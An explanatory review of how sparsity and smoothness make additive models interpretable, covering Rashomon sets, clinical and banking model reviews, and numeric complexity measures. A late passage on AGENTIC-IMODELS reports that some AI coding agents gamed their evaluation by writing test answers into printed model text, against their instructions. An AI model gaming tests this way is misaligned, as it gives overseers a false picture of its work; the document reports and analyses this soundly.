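If several models fit equally well, a reader can ask what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts a collection of models instead of a single one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this practical in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. They use stepped curves and penalise the total number of steps. The Rashomon set, used earlier in an argument about accuracy, is here a set of models to search. In their main examples, it contains every model whose penalised loss is at most 1% above the lowest.

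For a fixed set of steps, a model is a list of heights, one for each step, and the good models form a rounded region in the space of all such lists. The researchers fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside this region. An ellipsoid has a short formula, so a computer can quickly draw models from it at random or find the one that best meets a given request. To study models with fewer steps, the computer can cut the ellipsoid with a plane on which neighbouring steps have equal heights. Making this cut takes less than a thousandth of a second, while fitting a new ellipsoid takes five minutes or more.

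One use is to find the range of a feature's importance over all the good models. Importance here is the average size of the feature's effect. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was more important than any other feature even in the model that relied on it least, which is much stronger evidence that it matters than a high rank in one model. If a feature's range starts near zero, some good model can do without it, but the feature may still have an effect.

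Another use is to test whether a jump is necessary. In the same dataset, the curve for blood pressure had an upward jump near 60. A user might want a curve that only falls, and the search found such a model within the set in 0.04 seconds. Two other requests removed the jump by changing particular steps. The resulting models were outside the set, and the nearest good models kept a small jump. The data therefore allow only some of the curves without the jump.

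Zhong and colleagues also returned to the P/F ratio in MIMIC-II, where their best model had a deep dip around 330. They drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. Of these, 7,012 had a downward jump at the same place, and some of the others had an upward one. The step there held only 0.012% of the patients, which is about three people if the dataset was as large as the one in the earlier study. The height of such a step hardly affects the loss, so it can take almost any value in a good model.

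This is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation that the drop at 332 comes from patients with filled-in values. If there were many such patients, their step would hold more than three people. Perhaps the narrow step lies just beside the filled-in value, or the two teams prepared the data differently. Checking the raw data would settle the question, but the 70% share can't, because it isn't the probability that the jump is real. With dozens of step heights, most models drawn at random from an ellipsoid lie near its edge, where the fit is close to the worst that the researchers allow. All the models also use the same possible steps and assume that effects add together.

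Few users will want to look through thousands of versions of a model, and they don't have to, because a team can audit the data with a detailed model and give them a simple one. In the hospital examples, this also matters for safety. A model that has learned that severe kidney trouble carries a lower risk than moderate trouble may predict deaths correctly for as long as doctors treat the severe cases aggressively. If a hospital used the same model to decide whom to treat, it could withdraw the care that made the risk low. A curve that doctors have corrected would fit the records less well but be safer to use for deciding treatment.

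The audit should check whether the simple model's errors vary with the features it leaves out. In the energy class example, flats rated one class better than usual for their age sell on average for 10 more than the model predicts. An agency could find this in an afternoon and either add the energy class to the model or tell its staff about the gap. The check requires a record of each flat's energy class, so a feature that the model drops is still worth collecting.

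## How can sparsity and smoothness be rated qualitatively?

An audit works only if people can read the model in the first place. Sudjianto and Zhang rate readability by judgement because, in their view, interpretability is a loosely defined concept with no common quantitative measure. Their template is a form with eight rows. Five cover additivity, sparsity (of a model's components as well as its features), linearity, smoothness and monotonicity. The other three are:

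- **Visualizability:** whether a reader can see the effects in a plot.
- **Projection:** whether the model combines features into weighted sums, preferably of few features.
- **Segmentation:** whether the model splits the cases into groups with separate formulas, preferably few groups.

Each row has a local rating, for a single case and others close to it, and a global rating, for the whole dataset. Four stars mean the model has the property automatically, three mean a modeller can easily impose it, two mean a modeller can impose it roughly, and one means the model can't have it. In the final row, the stars instead rate overall interpretability, from "really poor" (one) to nearly perfect (four).

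The table shows the ratings for five types of model. A generalized linear model is an additive model with only straight-line effects. A single-index model tree sorts cases into groups and fits one curve to a weighted sum of features in each group.

| Model | Sparsity (local / global) | Smoothness (local / global) | Overall (local / global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
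| ExNN | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| GAMI-Net | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Single-index model tree | 3 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 2.5 |

### Why local and global ratings differ

Sudjianto and Zhang don't explain each rating, but the structure of the models suggests the reasons. Suppose a single-index model tree puts flats under 20 years old in one group and older flats in another. Flats aged 15 and 16 are on the same curve, which the modeller can easily make smooth, so the tree gets three stars for local smoothness. At 20 years the prediction switches to the other group's curve, and the two curves need not meet there. A flat's predicted price could drop by 10 when it turns 20, so the tree gets one star for global smoothness.

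The sparse ReLU network gets four stars for local smoothness because each group has a linear formula, which is perfectly smooth. Neighbouring formulas always meet at the boundary between groups, so the prediction can have a corner there, like the plain age effect at 20 years, but not a jump. Corners are a smaller fault than jumps, so the global rating falls only to three.

The tree also loses a star for global sparsity because each group may need only three features, but those three can differ between groups. With eight groups, a reader might have to learn 24 features to understand the whole tree.

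### What the stars leave out

The stars rate types of model, and two models of the same type can differ greatly. A linear model with three features and one with 300 both get three stars for sparsity, because a modeller could easily have restricted the number of features in either. Both also get four stars overall. Nine of the ten sparsity ratings are three stars, so they do little to distinguish even between types. Smoothness ratings vary more, but a three-star model can still have a curve that nobody has smoothed.

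The paper's case study shows how much the fitted model matters. Sudjianto and Zhang trained a small ReLU network on 16,000 mortgage records, half of them defaults. The network contained 62 linear formulas, 14 of which covered a single case or only cases with the same outcome. They merged the 62 groups into three, roughly corresponding to borrowers of low, medium and high credit quality, and fitted a new formula to each. The AUC on test data rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839. A bank's reviewer would much rather read three formulas than 62, but the template has no row for this improvement.

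There is also no rule for combining the rows into an overall rating. The sparse ReLU network has one more star than the tree for global sparsity and two more for global smoothness, yet both get 2.5 stars overall. ExNN and GAMI-Net have identical ratings for sparsity and smoothness, but GAMI-Net gets half a star more overall, probably because ExNN applies its curves to combinations of features, which are harder to read. Another reviewer might weigh the same ratings differently and reach a different overall rating.

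The paper also reports no test of whether different raters would give the same stars. The two researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and they helped develop three of the five models and the software for reading a fourth. The template is more useful as a checklist before training, when a team is choosing a type of model and wants to know which properties it will have to impose.

### Rating the fitted model

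Sudjianto and Zhang give additive models 3.5 stars overall, both locally and globally. Both versions of the flat model are additive, so both get 3.5. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at the fitted effects and can ask three questions about them:

| Question | Area and a plain age effect | Twelve features and a rippled age effect |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader name every feature? | Yes | Only with the list at hand |
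| Can a reader describe each curve in one sentence? | Yes | Yes, with some effort |
| Can a reader explain each bend from knowledge of the market? | Probably: after 20 years, buyers may care more about renovation than age | No obvious reason for a reversal every two or three years |

The ripple passes the second question only because it is regular enough to sum up as a wave on a slope.

The third question distinguishes the models best, but it also gives a reviewer the most room to invent explanations. For example, a reviewer might explain the curve by supposing that buildings in this city are repainted every five years and that buyers pay more for fresh paint. Maintenance records could confirm or refute this explanation, but without them it is only speculation that fits the curve.

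### Reading a curve and accepting it

Doctors can read a curve correctly and still disagree about whether it belongs in a model. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, twelve clinicians were mostly right about what the curves showed, and they also had to decide which of the eight effects to keep. The researchers had picked four that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

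The doctors' agreement on which effects to keep was almost exactly at chance level. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The researchers had expected a low value and think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many effects and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only effects that matched what they knew. Reading an effect and accepting it are therefore separate judgements, and a review form that combines them in one rating will hide the disagreement.

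The doctors' comments also support smoothness as a criterion. In seven comments, doctors complained about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature, and in five they described linear relationships as easy to interpret. In five others, they objected to steps that were almost too narrow to find with the cursor.

Several of the same researchers later had a complete model reviewed. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an EBM on 15,589 intensive care stays at a German hospital to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The data had 1,423 features. An automatic search reduced the model to 80 curves and five joint effects, each of two features, so that people could inspect it in a reasonable time.

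Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through all 85 effects together. They had agreed beforehand on four possible problems, and an effect could have more than one.

| Problem | Effects with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
| It reflects how the hospital recorded the data | 8 | 6 |
| It contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
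| Nobody can clearly determine what it means | 17 | 10 |

In all, 33 effects had a problem, and the team removed 18 of them, including all five joint effects. One of the removed curves was for hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood. It showed higher risk between about 25% and 28.5% than on either side, although physicians expect risk to keep rising as hematocrit falls. Five other curves were for a test of how quickly blood clots. The team noticed that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so the old pattern would not hold for new patients, even if the curves were smoothed.

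The review took four hours, or just under three minutes per effect. At that pace, reviewing a model with all 1,423 features would have taken about 67 hours. Sparsity can therefore determine whether an expert review happens at all, even if no user has to hold the whole model in mind.

Hegselmann and colleagues credit the review with better performance on new data, but the gain in AUC probably came from dropping the joint effects. The AUC rose from 0.646 with all 85 effects to 0.680 with the 67 that remained. A model with the 80 curves and no joint effects had already reached 0.681, so removing another 13 curves made almost no difference. On the researchers' main measure, which is better suited to rare outcomes, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, a change smaller than the variation between different splits of the data.

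Most effects had at least a trace of some problem, which made it hard to decide which ones to remove. The researchers removed an effect only when its problem was clear and affected many patients. They kept a peak in risk at age 60, for example, although they could see no obvious explanation for it. They call their rule vague and expect that different reviewers would often disagree about what to remove.

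### Removing a bend or keeping it

A reviewer can edit part of a curve instead of keeping or deleting all of it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of a fitted model by hand. It can flatten part of a curve, replace it with a straight line or make it only rise, and it records every change.

A physician on the research team edited a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's curve for body temperature had a peak in risk at about 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, and so replaced the peak with a straight line.

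The curve for breathing rate shows why an expert may prefer a less simple shape. It fluctuated at rates above normal, where risk should only rise. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a level stretch between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children with mild asthma or similar conditions often breathe that fast without having sepsis, so the level stretch was probably a real signal. The team kept it by choosing the smallest edit that stopped the curve from falling. A curvature penalty can't distinguish the level stretch from the fluctuations in this way, because it doesn't take asthma into account.

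The researchers also edited a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. They replaced a jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from age 81, and they removed the effect of asthma. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because patients with asthma get more intensive care. Severe kidney trouble looked safer than moderate trouble for the same reason.

Another edit raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, because the original curve gave them about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. An overall score barely changes when one end of one curve is edited, so a reviewer has to check the affected cases separately. GAM Changer also showed that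 the 28 patients were disproportionately women.

Experts in other fields also disagreed about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. In one curve, the predicted chance of repaying rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8% and then fell. Five of the seven thought the rise made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans.

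Those five still disagreed about what to do. Two raised the low end of the curve anyway. One of them wanted the effect to go in only one direction and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect experience. The other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the rise and smoothed out small bumps that looked like overfitting, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. Even when a bend has a good explanation, the decision to keep it can depend on fairness, on what a lender can defend to a customer, and on how much the reviewer trusts the data.

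The sample had only seven people, all of whom already used additive models at work. The researchers recruited them through the online forum of the software that produces EBMs, so they may have been more comfortable with such curves than most reviewers.

### Explanations that come too easily

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, studied how data scientists question a model. They first interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners and drew up six things that people want to know:

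1. How much did each feature contribute to this prediction?
2. Why do these cases have different predictions?
3. What would change the prediction?
4. Which other cases are similar?
5. Where is the model unreliable?
6. Which features matter most?

In an additive model, having few features and smooth curves helps most with the first three questions. Answering the fourth and fifth also requires the data. A smooth curve for the age of flats looks as definite at 90 years, with perhaps three sales, as at 10 years, with perhaps 300. Gamut, the tool that Hohman and colleagues built, therefore draws a small histogram under each curve to show where the data are.

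Twelve professional data scientists then used Gamut to explore models of house prices, heart disease and other subjects. All of them answered the prepared questions, but many were eager to explain what they saw without first asking whether it was right, even though they had spent five minutes writing down their own expectations before opening each model. The intensive care team noticed that they also tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust that the model had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret.

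Any rating that depends on explaining bends has a serious weakness, because a reviewer with a good imagination will pass almost every curve. One safeguard is to require evidence from outside the model, such as the maintenance records for the five-year ripple. A team could also mix in some false curves, for example by turning a few real ones upside down. If the reviewers explain the false curves just as readily, their explanations of the real ones deserve little weight.

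One participant in the Gamut study noticed that people often look only at the most important features. In the charts of individual predictions, however, the many small effects at the end sometimes added up to a noticeable part of the total. In the larger flat model, the ten weak features can together move a price by up to 20. A reviewer who calls the model simple after reading only the two big curves overlooks this combined effect.

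### Model review in banks

Banks have had a formal reason to do such reviews since 2011, when US regulators issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. In 2021, Sudjianto and Zhang relied on this guidance and on a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In the handbook, the OCC instructed examiners to check whether a bank considered explainability when it rated its AI models.

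Neither document is still in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew both the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance and the handbook.

The text that replaced them, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main idea behind Sudjianto and Zhang's template. Validation still includes conceptual soundness, which means checking a model's design, assumptions and data as well as its results. Where evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, the regulators suggest alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. They also write that more complex models have more inherent risk. But they set no limit on the number of features, no standard for the shape of a curve and no rating scale,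 so each bank has to choose its own method.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A later OCC framework for examiners (2026) deals mainly with those systems and confirms that the April guidance applies to other kinds of AI model. An additive model of credit risk would normally fall under the guidance.

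The guidance doesn't clearly settle whether a very sparse score counts as a model. It covers "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory and leaves out simple arithmetic. A loan officer can add up a score with five whole-number weights by hand, but a statistical method may have chosen the weights. If a bank decides that such a score isn't a model, the features it leaves out may go unchecked.

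The guidance also describes "effective challenge", a critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Independence is particularly important for effect curves, because a model's developer has the most practice at explaining the bends in them. In the intensive care review, one of the three reviewers was the model's developer.

Some of the pressure for simple curves comes from customers. US lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, and two of the data scientists in the GAM Changer study said they had to remove odd patterns because the explanations would make no sense to an applicant. One of them described calls in which applicants demand an explanation on the spot. At that person's company, a legal compliance team inspects how the model behaves and decides which features to keep.

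## How can sparsity and smoothness be measured in numbers?

A bank that doesn't want to rely only on its reviewers' judgement has to choose its own measures, and the obvious first one is the number of features. The plain flat model has two features. For most real models, the number depends on what the bank decides to count.

### Counting features

Suppose the storey of a flat changes its predicted price by at most 10 units of currency. A strict count of the features a model uses includes the storey, because changing it changes the prediction, but a reader could safely ignore it. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) often have many effects this small, since they train on every feature in turn. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) therefore score every EBM as using all the available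 features.

One feature can also take up many columns. Most methods can't use the name of a district directly, so software turns it into yes-or-no columns. Twelve districts usually need eleven columns, with "no" in all of them for the twelfth district. Counting weights then gives eleven for a single fact about the flat. If a sparsity penalty removes seven of the columns, the model looks simpler, but the reader still has to know the district, and that eight districts now share one price level.

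When some features are built from others, the number of facts someone has to collect can differ from the number of effects they have to look up, so it seems best to report both. A model with area, number of rooms and area per room needs two facts about the flat but has three effects, and adding a room changes two of the effects at once. The "amenity score" that combined ten weak features counts as one effect but needs ten facts, and the model that uses it needs twelve facts in total but has only three effects.

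### Weighting features by their influence

Simply counting features gives equal weight to features such as area and storey. Chang and colleagues' feature density avoids this because it is based on how much each feature reduces the error. Several other measures use the size of each feature's effect.

Take the flat model with twelve features, but with the plain age curve. If floor areas have a standard deviation of 20 m² and ages are evenly spread between 0 and 40 years, the area effect has a standard deviation of 80 and the age effect about 19. If each of the ten weak effects has a standard deviation of 1, area has 73% of the total influence, age has 18% and each weak feature has 0.91%.

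| Measure | Features |
|---|---|
| Any effect at all | 12 |
| At least 1% of the influence | 2 |
| At least 0.9% of the influence | 12 |
| Smallest set with 80% of the influence | 2 |
| Smallest set with 95% of the influence | 7 |
| Equivalent number of equal features, from entropy | 2.6 |

Thresholds are easy to explain, but a slight change in one can raise the count from 2 to 12. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of AI systems that read documents, uses such a threshold to count groups of features, which also deals with the problem of the eleven district columns. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) takes the smallest set of features that holds a chosen share of the influence and divides its size by the total number of features, so the 80% set scores 2/12 = 0.17.

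Entropy needs no threshold. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines the complexity of an explanation as

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the first feature's share of the influence. The result is 0 if one feature has all the influence and ln 12 = 2.48 if twelve features have equal shares. The flat model scores 0.96, the same as e^0.96 = 2.6 equal features. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this measure convenient to compute but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity.

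Another weakness is that the measure, when applied to a single prediction as its definition intends, depends on whether the curves are centred. In the plain model, a ten-year-old flat of 75 m² gets +60 for area and −30 for age, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If the average flat in the data has 75 m² and the average age effect is −45, centring the curves changes these effects to 0 and +15. Age then has all the influence and the entropy is 0, although the model and the prediction are the same.

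*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes effective complexity instead. This is the smallest number of top features that someone has to hold fixed to keep the average change in the prediction within a chosen tolerance while all the others vary. Because the others vary together, the measure can detect interactions and weak effects that add up to a noticeable one. But someone still has to choose the tolerance.

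### Three measures for any model

None of these measures captures the shape of an effect. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) propose three measures that together cover features, interactions and shapes. Their measures need only a model's predictions, so they work for black boxes as well as additive models.

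To find the **number of features used**, a program takes a sample of cases. For each feature, it replaces the value in each case with a value from another case, and counts the feature if any prediction changes. The district counts as one feature if the program changes it before the software splits it into columns. A small sample can miss a feature that rarely matters. If a decision tree uses the storey for only 5% of flats, a sample of 10 flats has a 60% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance. In tests on Boston house prices, the counts for decision trees were off by 0.28 features on average with 10 cases and exactly right with 500.

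The other two measures start from an average effect curve for each feature. The program divides the feature's range into short intervals, calculates the average change in the prediction from one end of each interval to the other, and adds up the changes. For an additive model, this recovers the effect curves. **Interaction strength** is the squared difference between the model's predictions and the sum of these curves, divided by the total squared variation in the predictions, so it is 0 for an additive model.

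In the earlier example with new and old buildings, leaving out the interaction doubled the squared error, yet the interaction's strength is only about 0.06 (400/6,800). The strength is low because the measure compares the interaction only with the model's own predictions, which vary mostly with area.

**Main effect complexity** describes how many numbers it takes to write down a typical curve. For each curve, the program does the following:

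1. Fit one straight line to the curve.
2. If the line explains less than 95% of the curve's variance, split the range and fit a separate line to each part. Keep adding breakpoints until the lines explain 95%.
3. Set slopes to zero wherever the fit stays above 95%.
4. Count the segments and the non-zero slopes, and subtract 1.

The plain age effect needs two segments, one of which is level, so its complexity is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. A straight line has a complexity of 1. (The printed algorithm counts only slopes above zero, which would give a falling age curve 1 instead of 2, but the text says non-zero.)

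The program then averages over the features, weighting each curve by its variance. In the plain flat model, the area curve has a variance of 6,400 and the age curve has a variance of 375, so the bend at 20 years raises the average only slightly above 1, to (6,400 × 1 + 375 × 2) / 6,775 = 1.06.

The rippled age curve also has a complexity of 2, despite its eight reversals in the first 20 years. With ages evenly spread between 0 and 40 years, the ripple makes up only about 4% of the curve's variance, which is within the 5% tolerance. Molnar and colleagues found tolerances between 1% and 10% visually reasonable, and at 1% the ripple would have increased the complexity.

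The measures can still help to choose between equally accurate models. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine and a random forest had the same error, but the support vector machine had a main effect complexity of 1.0 and an interaction strength of 0.12, while the forest scored 1.7 and 0.30. On the same data, a decision tree with a single feature and a depth of two scored 3.0 for main effect complexity, even though it has at most four possible answers and almost anyone could use it. The researchers acknowledge that the measure depends only on the function and not on the form in which people see it.

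### Searching with the measures

Molnar and colleagues also searched for models that trade the three measures against error. They used data on 4,870 white wines rated for quality from 0 to 10, and tried 500 combinations of settings for six types of model. The search produced a Pareto front of 27 models, with average errors from 0.41 to 0.63. The table shows four of them.

| Selected for | Average error | Features | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
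|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Lowest error with only straight-line effects | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest error with interaction strength up to 0.2 | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Lowest error with up to 7 features | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Restricting the model to straight lines reduced predictive performance about as much here as restricting it to a few features. The loss from using few features may be overstated, though, because the search could reduce their number only indirectly, through settings such as a larger penalty or a smaller tree.

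Schneider and colleagues later added the choice of features to the search. They also replaced main effect complexity with the share of features whose effect both rises and falls. For boosted trees, the search can force an effect to go in one direction, and any feature without that constraint counts as reversing, regardless of its actual curve. On 20 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the search found a model that removed the EBM from the Pareto front in about 46% of runs. This is partly because the EBM automatically got the worst possible score for features and for reversals, so a competitor had to match it only on accuracy and interactions.

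### Three shapes for the age of a flat

The measures of shape give conflicting results even for simple curves, as three possible age effects between 0 and 40 years illustrate. The original falls by 3 a year to −60 at year 20 and then stays level. The staircase also reaches −60, but in ten drops of 6, one every second year. The wave swings gently by 5 either way and peaks at 0, 20 and 40 years.

| Measure | Original with corner | Staircase | Gentle wave |
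|---|---|---|---|
| Turning points | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Straight segments for an exact fit | 2 | 11 | no finite number |
| Straight segments with 5% misfit allowed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Curvature integral | infinite | infinite | 4.9 |
| Total movement | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The wave is the hardest curve by turning points and the easiest by curvature. Under the effort formula based on people's ratings, it scores 3.63 against 1.72 for the other two. An exact count of segments separates the staircase from the original, but the 5% tolerance removes the difference. (Four segments for the wave assumes ideal breakpoints. Molnar and colleagues' program fixes one breakpoint before looking for the next, so it may need more.)

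The curvature integral, used as a penalty when fitting smooth curves, can't be used to rank the original and the staircase, because a corner and a jump both make it infinite. A program that measures the curve at regular intervals returns a finite number, but that number depends on the interval. With one measurement a year, the original scores 9 and the staircase 720. With one measurement a month, they score 108 and about 1.2 million, while the wave's score stays close to 5 at both intervals.

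The wave's score, like any curvature penalty, depends on the units. It is 4.9 when age is in years and 0.003 when age is in months, and writing prices in single units instead of thousands multiplies it by a million. These changes of units don't affect the number of turning points or segments. Replacing age with its logarithm would bend the straight lines, which could change the number of segments, but it would keep every turning point.

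FLAM penalises total movement, which statisticians call the variation norm. *Why Machine Learning Cannot Ignore Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (van der Laan and Rose, 2021) uses a version for several features as a general measure of a function's complexity. The norm stays finite when a function jumps and doesn't depend on the units of age. But it depends on the size of a function's swings as well as its shape, so the wave gets the lowest score simply because its swings are small.

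Munoz and colleagues' fluctuation ratio has a less obvious flaw. It is the share of neighbouring points on a curve where the direction changes, but the formula counts level as a direction. A curve that never reverses can therefore score above 0, although the researchers describe 0 as the score for such curves. With yearly points, the staircase never reverses but switches between level and falling 20 times out of a possible 39, so it scores 51%. The wave reverses three times and scores 8%. A modeller who relied on this ratio would reject the staircase in favour of the wave.

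### Which measures have researchers checked with people?

Researchers have checked the number of features, the number of operations and Abdul and colleagues' load score against people's speed or accuracy. They have checked turning points mainly against ratings of effort, though preliminary evidence also links turning points to reading errors.

The number of features is one of the best-supported measures, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only models with two and eight features, so their result doesn't show how much harder a model is to understand when it gains a fifth or a twentieth. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. The only models of that size in their experiment were neural networks, so people may have struggled because of the type of model instead of the number of operations.

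*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* started with 25 measures of a curve and narrowed them to five, partly based on how well each matched perceived complexity. Measures chosen this way tend to perform slightly better on the curves used to choose them than on new ones.

Molnar and colleagues didn't test their measures on readers. They argue that a model with a lower score takes less space to describe and that its effect curves represent it more reliably. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone finds a curve with a complexity of 4 harder to understand than one with a complexity of 2.

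### Using a language model as the reader

Tests with people are too slow to run on each of several hundred candidate models. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the reader instead. They wanted to build models that AI agents can understand when they analyse data, so the language model stands in for an agent, not a person.

Each test starts with artificial data from a known formula. A program fits a model to the data and prints the fitted model as text. A language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, then answers a question from that text alone. It may have to predict the output for a given case, find the input that would produce a certain output, or name the features that don't matter. The fitted model's score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly. Of the 200 tests, 43 were used during development and 157 were held back.

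Coding agents then wrote and revised new types of model, trying to raise both this score and accuracy on 65 datasets. Nine runs produced 467 models. On the held-back tests, ordinary linear regression scored highest of the 16 existing methods, with 69%. A new model called HingeEBM scored 71% and predicted far more accurately than linear regression.

Some agents cheated by writing the answers to the tests into the printed text, which their instructions prohibited. This happened with several models, mostly from one run, and those models scored much lower on the held-back questions. Among the models without this drop, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65.

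The scores also depend on the language model used. Those from the newer GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.83 with those from GPT-4o but were generally lower, and HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

The results don't show a simple benefit from sparsity. On the held-back tests, the language model answered 29% of questions correctly for linear data with two to four features and 90% for data with seven to nine active features. The pass rate therefore reflects more than the size of the model. This doesn't mean that more features help, because the questions also differed in other ways.

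### When the printed model is simpler than the real one

HingeEBM can score well on such tests without being simple. It first fits an additive model whose effects consist of straight pieces. If the remaining errors are large enough, it trains an EBM on them and adds the result. The model's printed text leaves out the EBM and shows each bent effect as a single straight line.

In an example from the paper, the true effect of the third feature has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. The printed model is

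1.97 × x₀ + 0.52 × x₁ + 1.54 × x₂ − 0.12

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is the name of an ordinary linear method. Singh and colleagues describe 1.54 as an approximation of the average effect, but an average of 0.3 and 1.5 can't be higher than both. It is close to the slope above zero, and they say elsewhere that the printed line is exact only above the last bend.

For a case with x₀ = 0, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −2, the printed equation gives about −3.2. The true value is −0.6, and the hidden parts of the model are there to bring its prediction closer to that value. A reader who applied the printed equation correctly would still get the model's prediction wrong by roughly 2.6, while the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.3.

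At least three of the other nine models that the researchers highlight also print something simpler than what they use to predict. Counting the features or bends in this printed summary measures only the summary. Anyone who reports such a count should also report how often the printed equation's results differ from the model's actual predictions by more than a set amount.

On a benchmark of 13 data analysis questions, the new models raised the average scores of four AI agents by 8% to 73%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Singh and colleagues write that it is unclear how well their score reflects what people understand, and leave that question to future studies with users.

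### Easy for a computer to explain

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) instead measures how quickly the computation needed for an explanation grows with the size of the model. One kind of explanation in the paper is the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, whatever the values of the others.

Suppose an agency lists a flat as "premium" if the plain model prices it at 300 or more. A ten-year-old flat of 75 m² qualifies with a price of 330. Its area alone guarantees this, because the price would be 300 even with the lowest age effect, −60. A small enough flat of the same age would be priced below 300, so age alone doesn't guarantee the listing.

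Finding such a set requires the highest and lowest points of every effect curve. A computer can calculate these piece by piece for a spline, so the work stays manageable as the model grows. For an effect curve from a neural network, Bassan and colleagues prove that no method is fast in every case, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This difference between the two disappears if each feature has only a few possible values, because the computer can try them all.

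They report the same difficulty for EBMs. But if an EBM's trees only cut a single feature at thresholds, its curve has at most one more step than there are cuts, and a computer can check every step. The result therefore shouldn't worry anyone who uses a standard EBM without interactions.

The type of curve doesn't always matter. For a numerical prediction from splines, a computer can quickly calculate Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features. For a yes-or-no decision, calculating them is hard with all three types of curve.

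Even counting the features that matter can be hard. When features take separate values, such as whole numbers of rooms, a weak feature can change a yes-or-no decision only if the other features' effects can add up to a total close to the cut-off. Checking whether any combination of values brings the total that close is hard for every type of additive model studied, including splines.

Bassan and colleagues call a model "more computationally interpretable" if its explanations are easier to compute, but this doesn't measure how easily a person can read them. Their results concern the worst case as models grow, whereas a person reads one particular graph. A reader can see the lowest point of a single broad dip at a glance, even if a neural network produced the curve. If a spline produced the rippled age curve, a computer could immediately find its highest and lowest points between 10 and 15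 years, but a reader would have to search for them.
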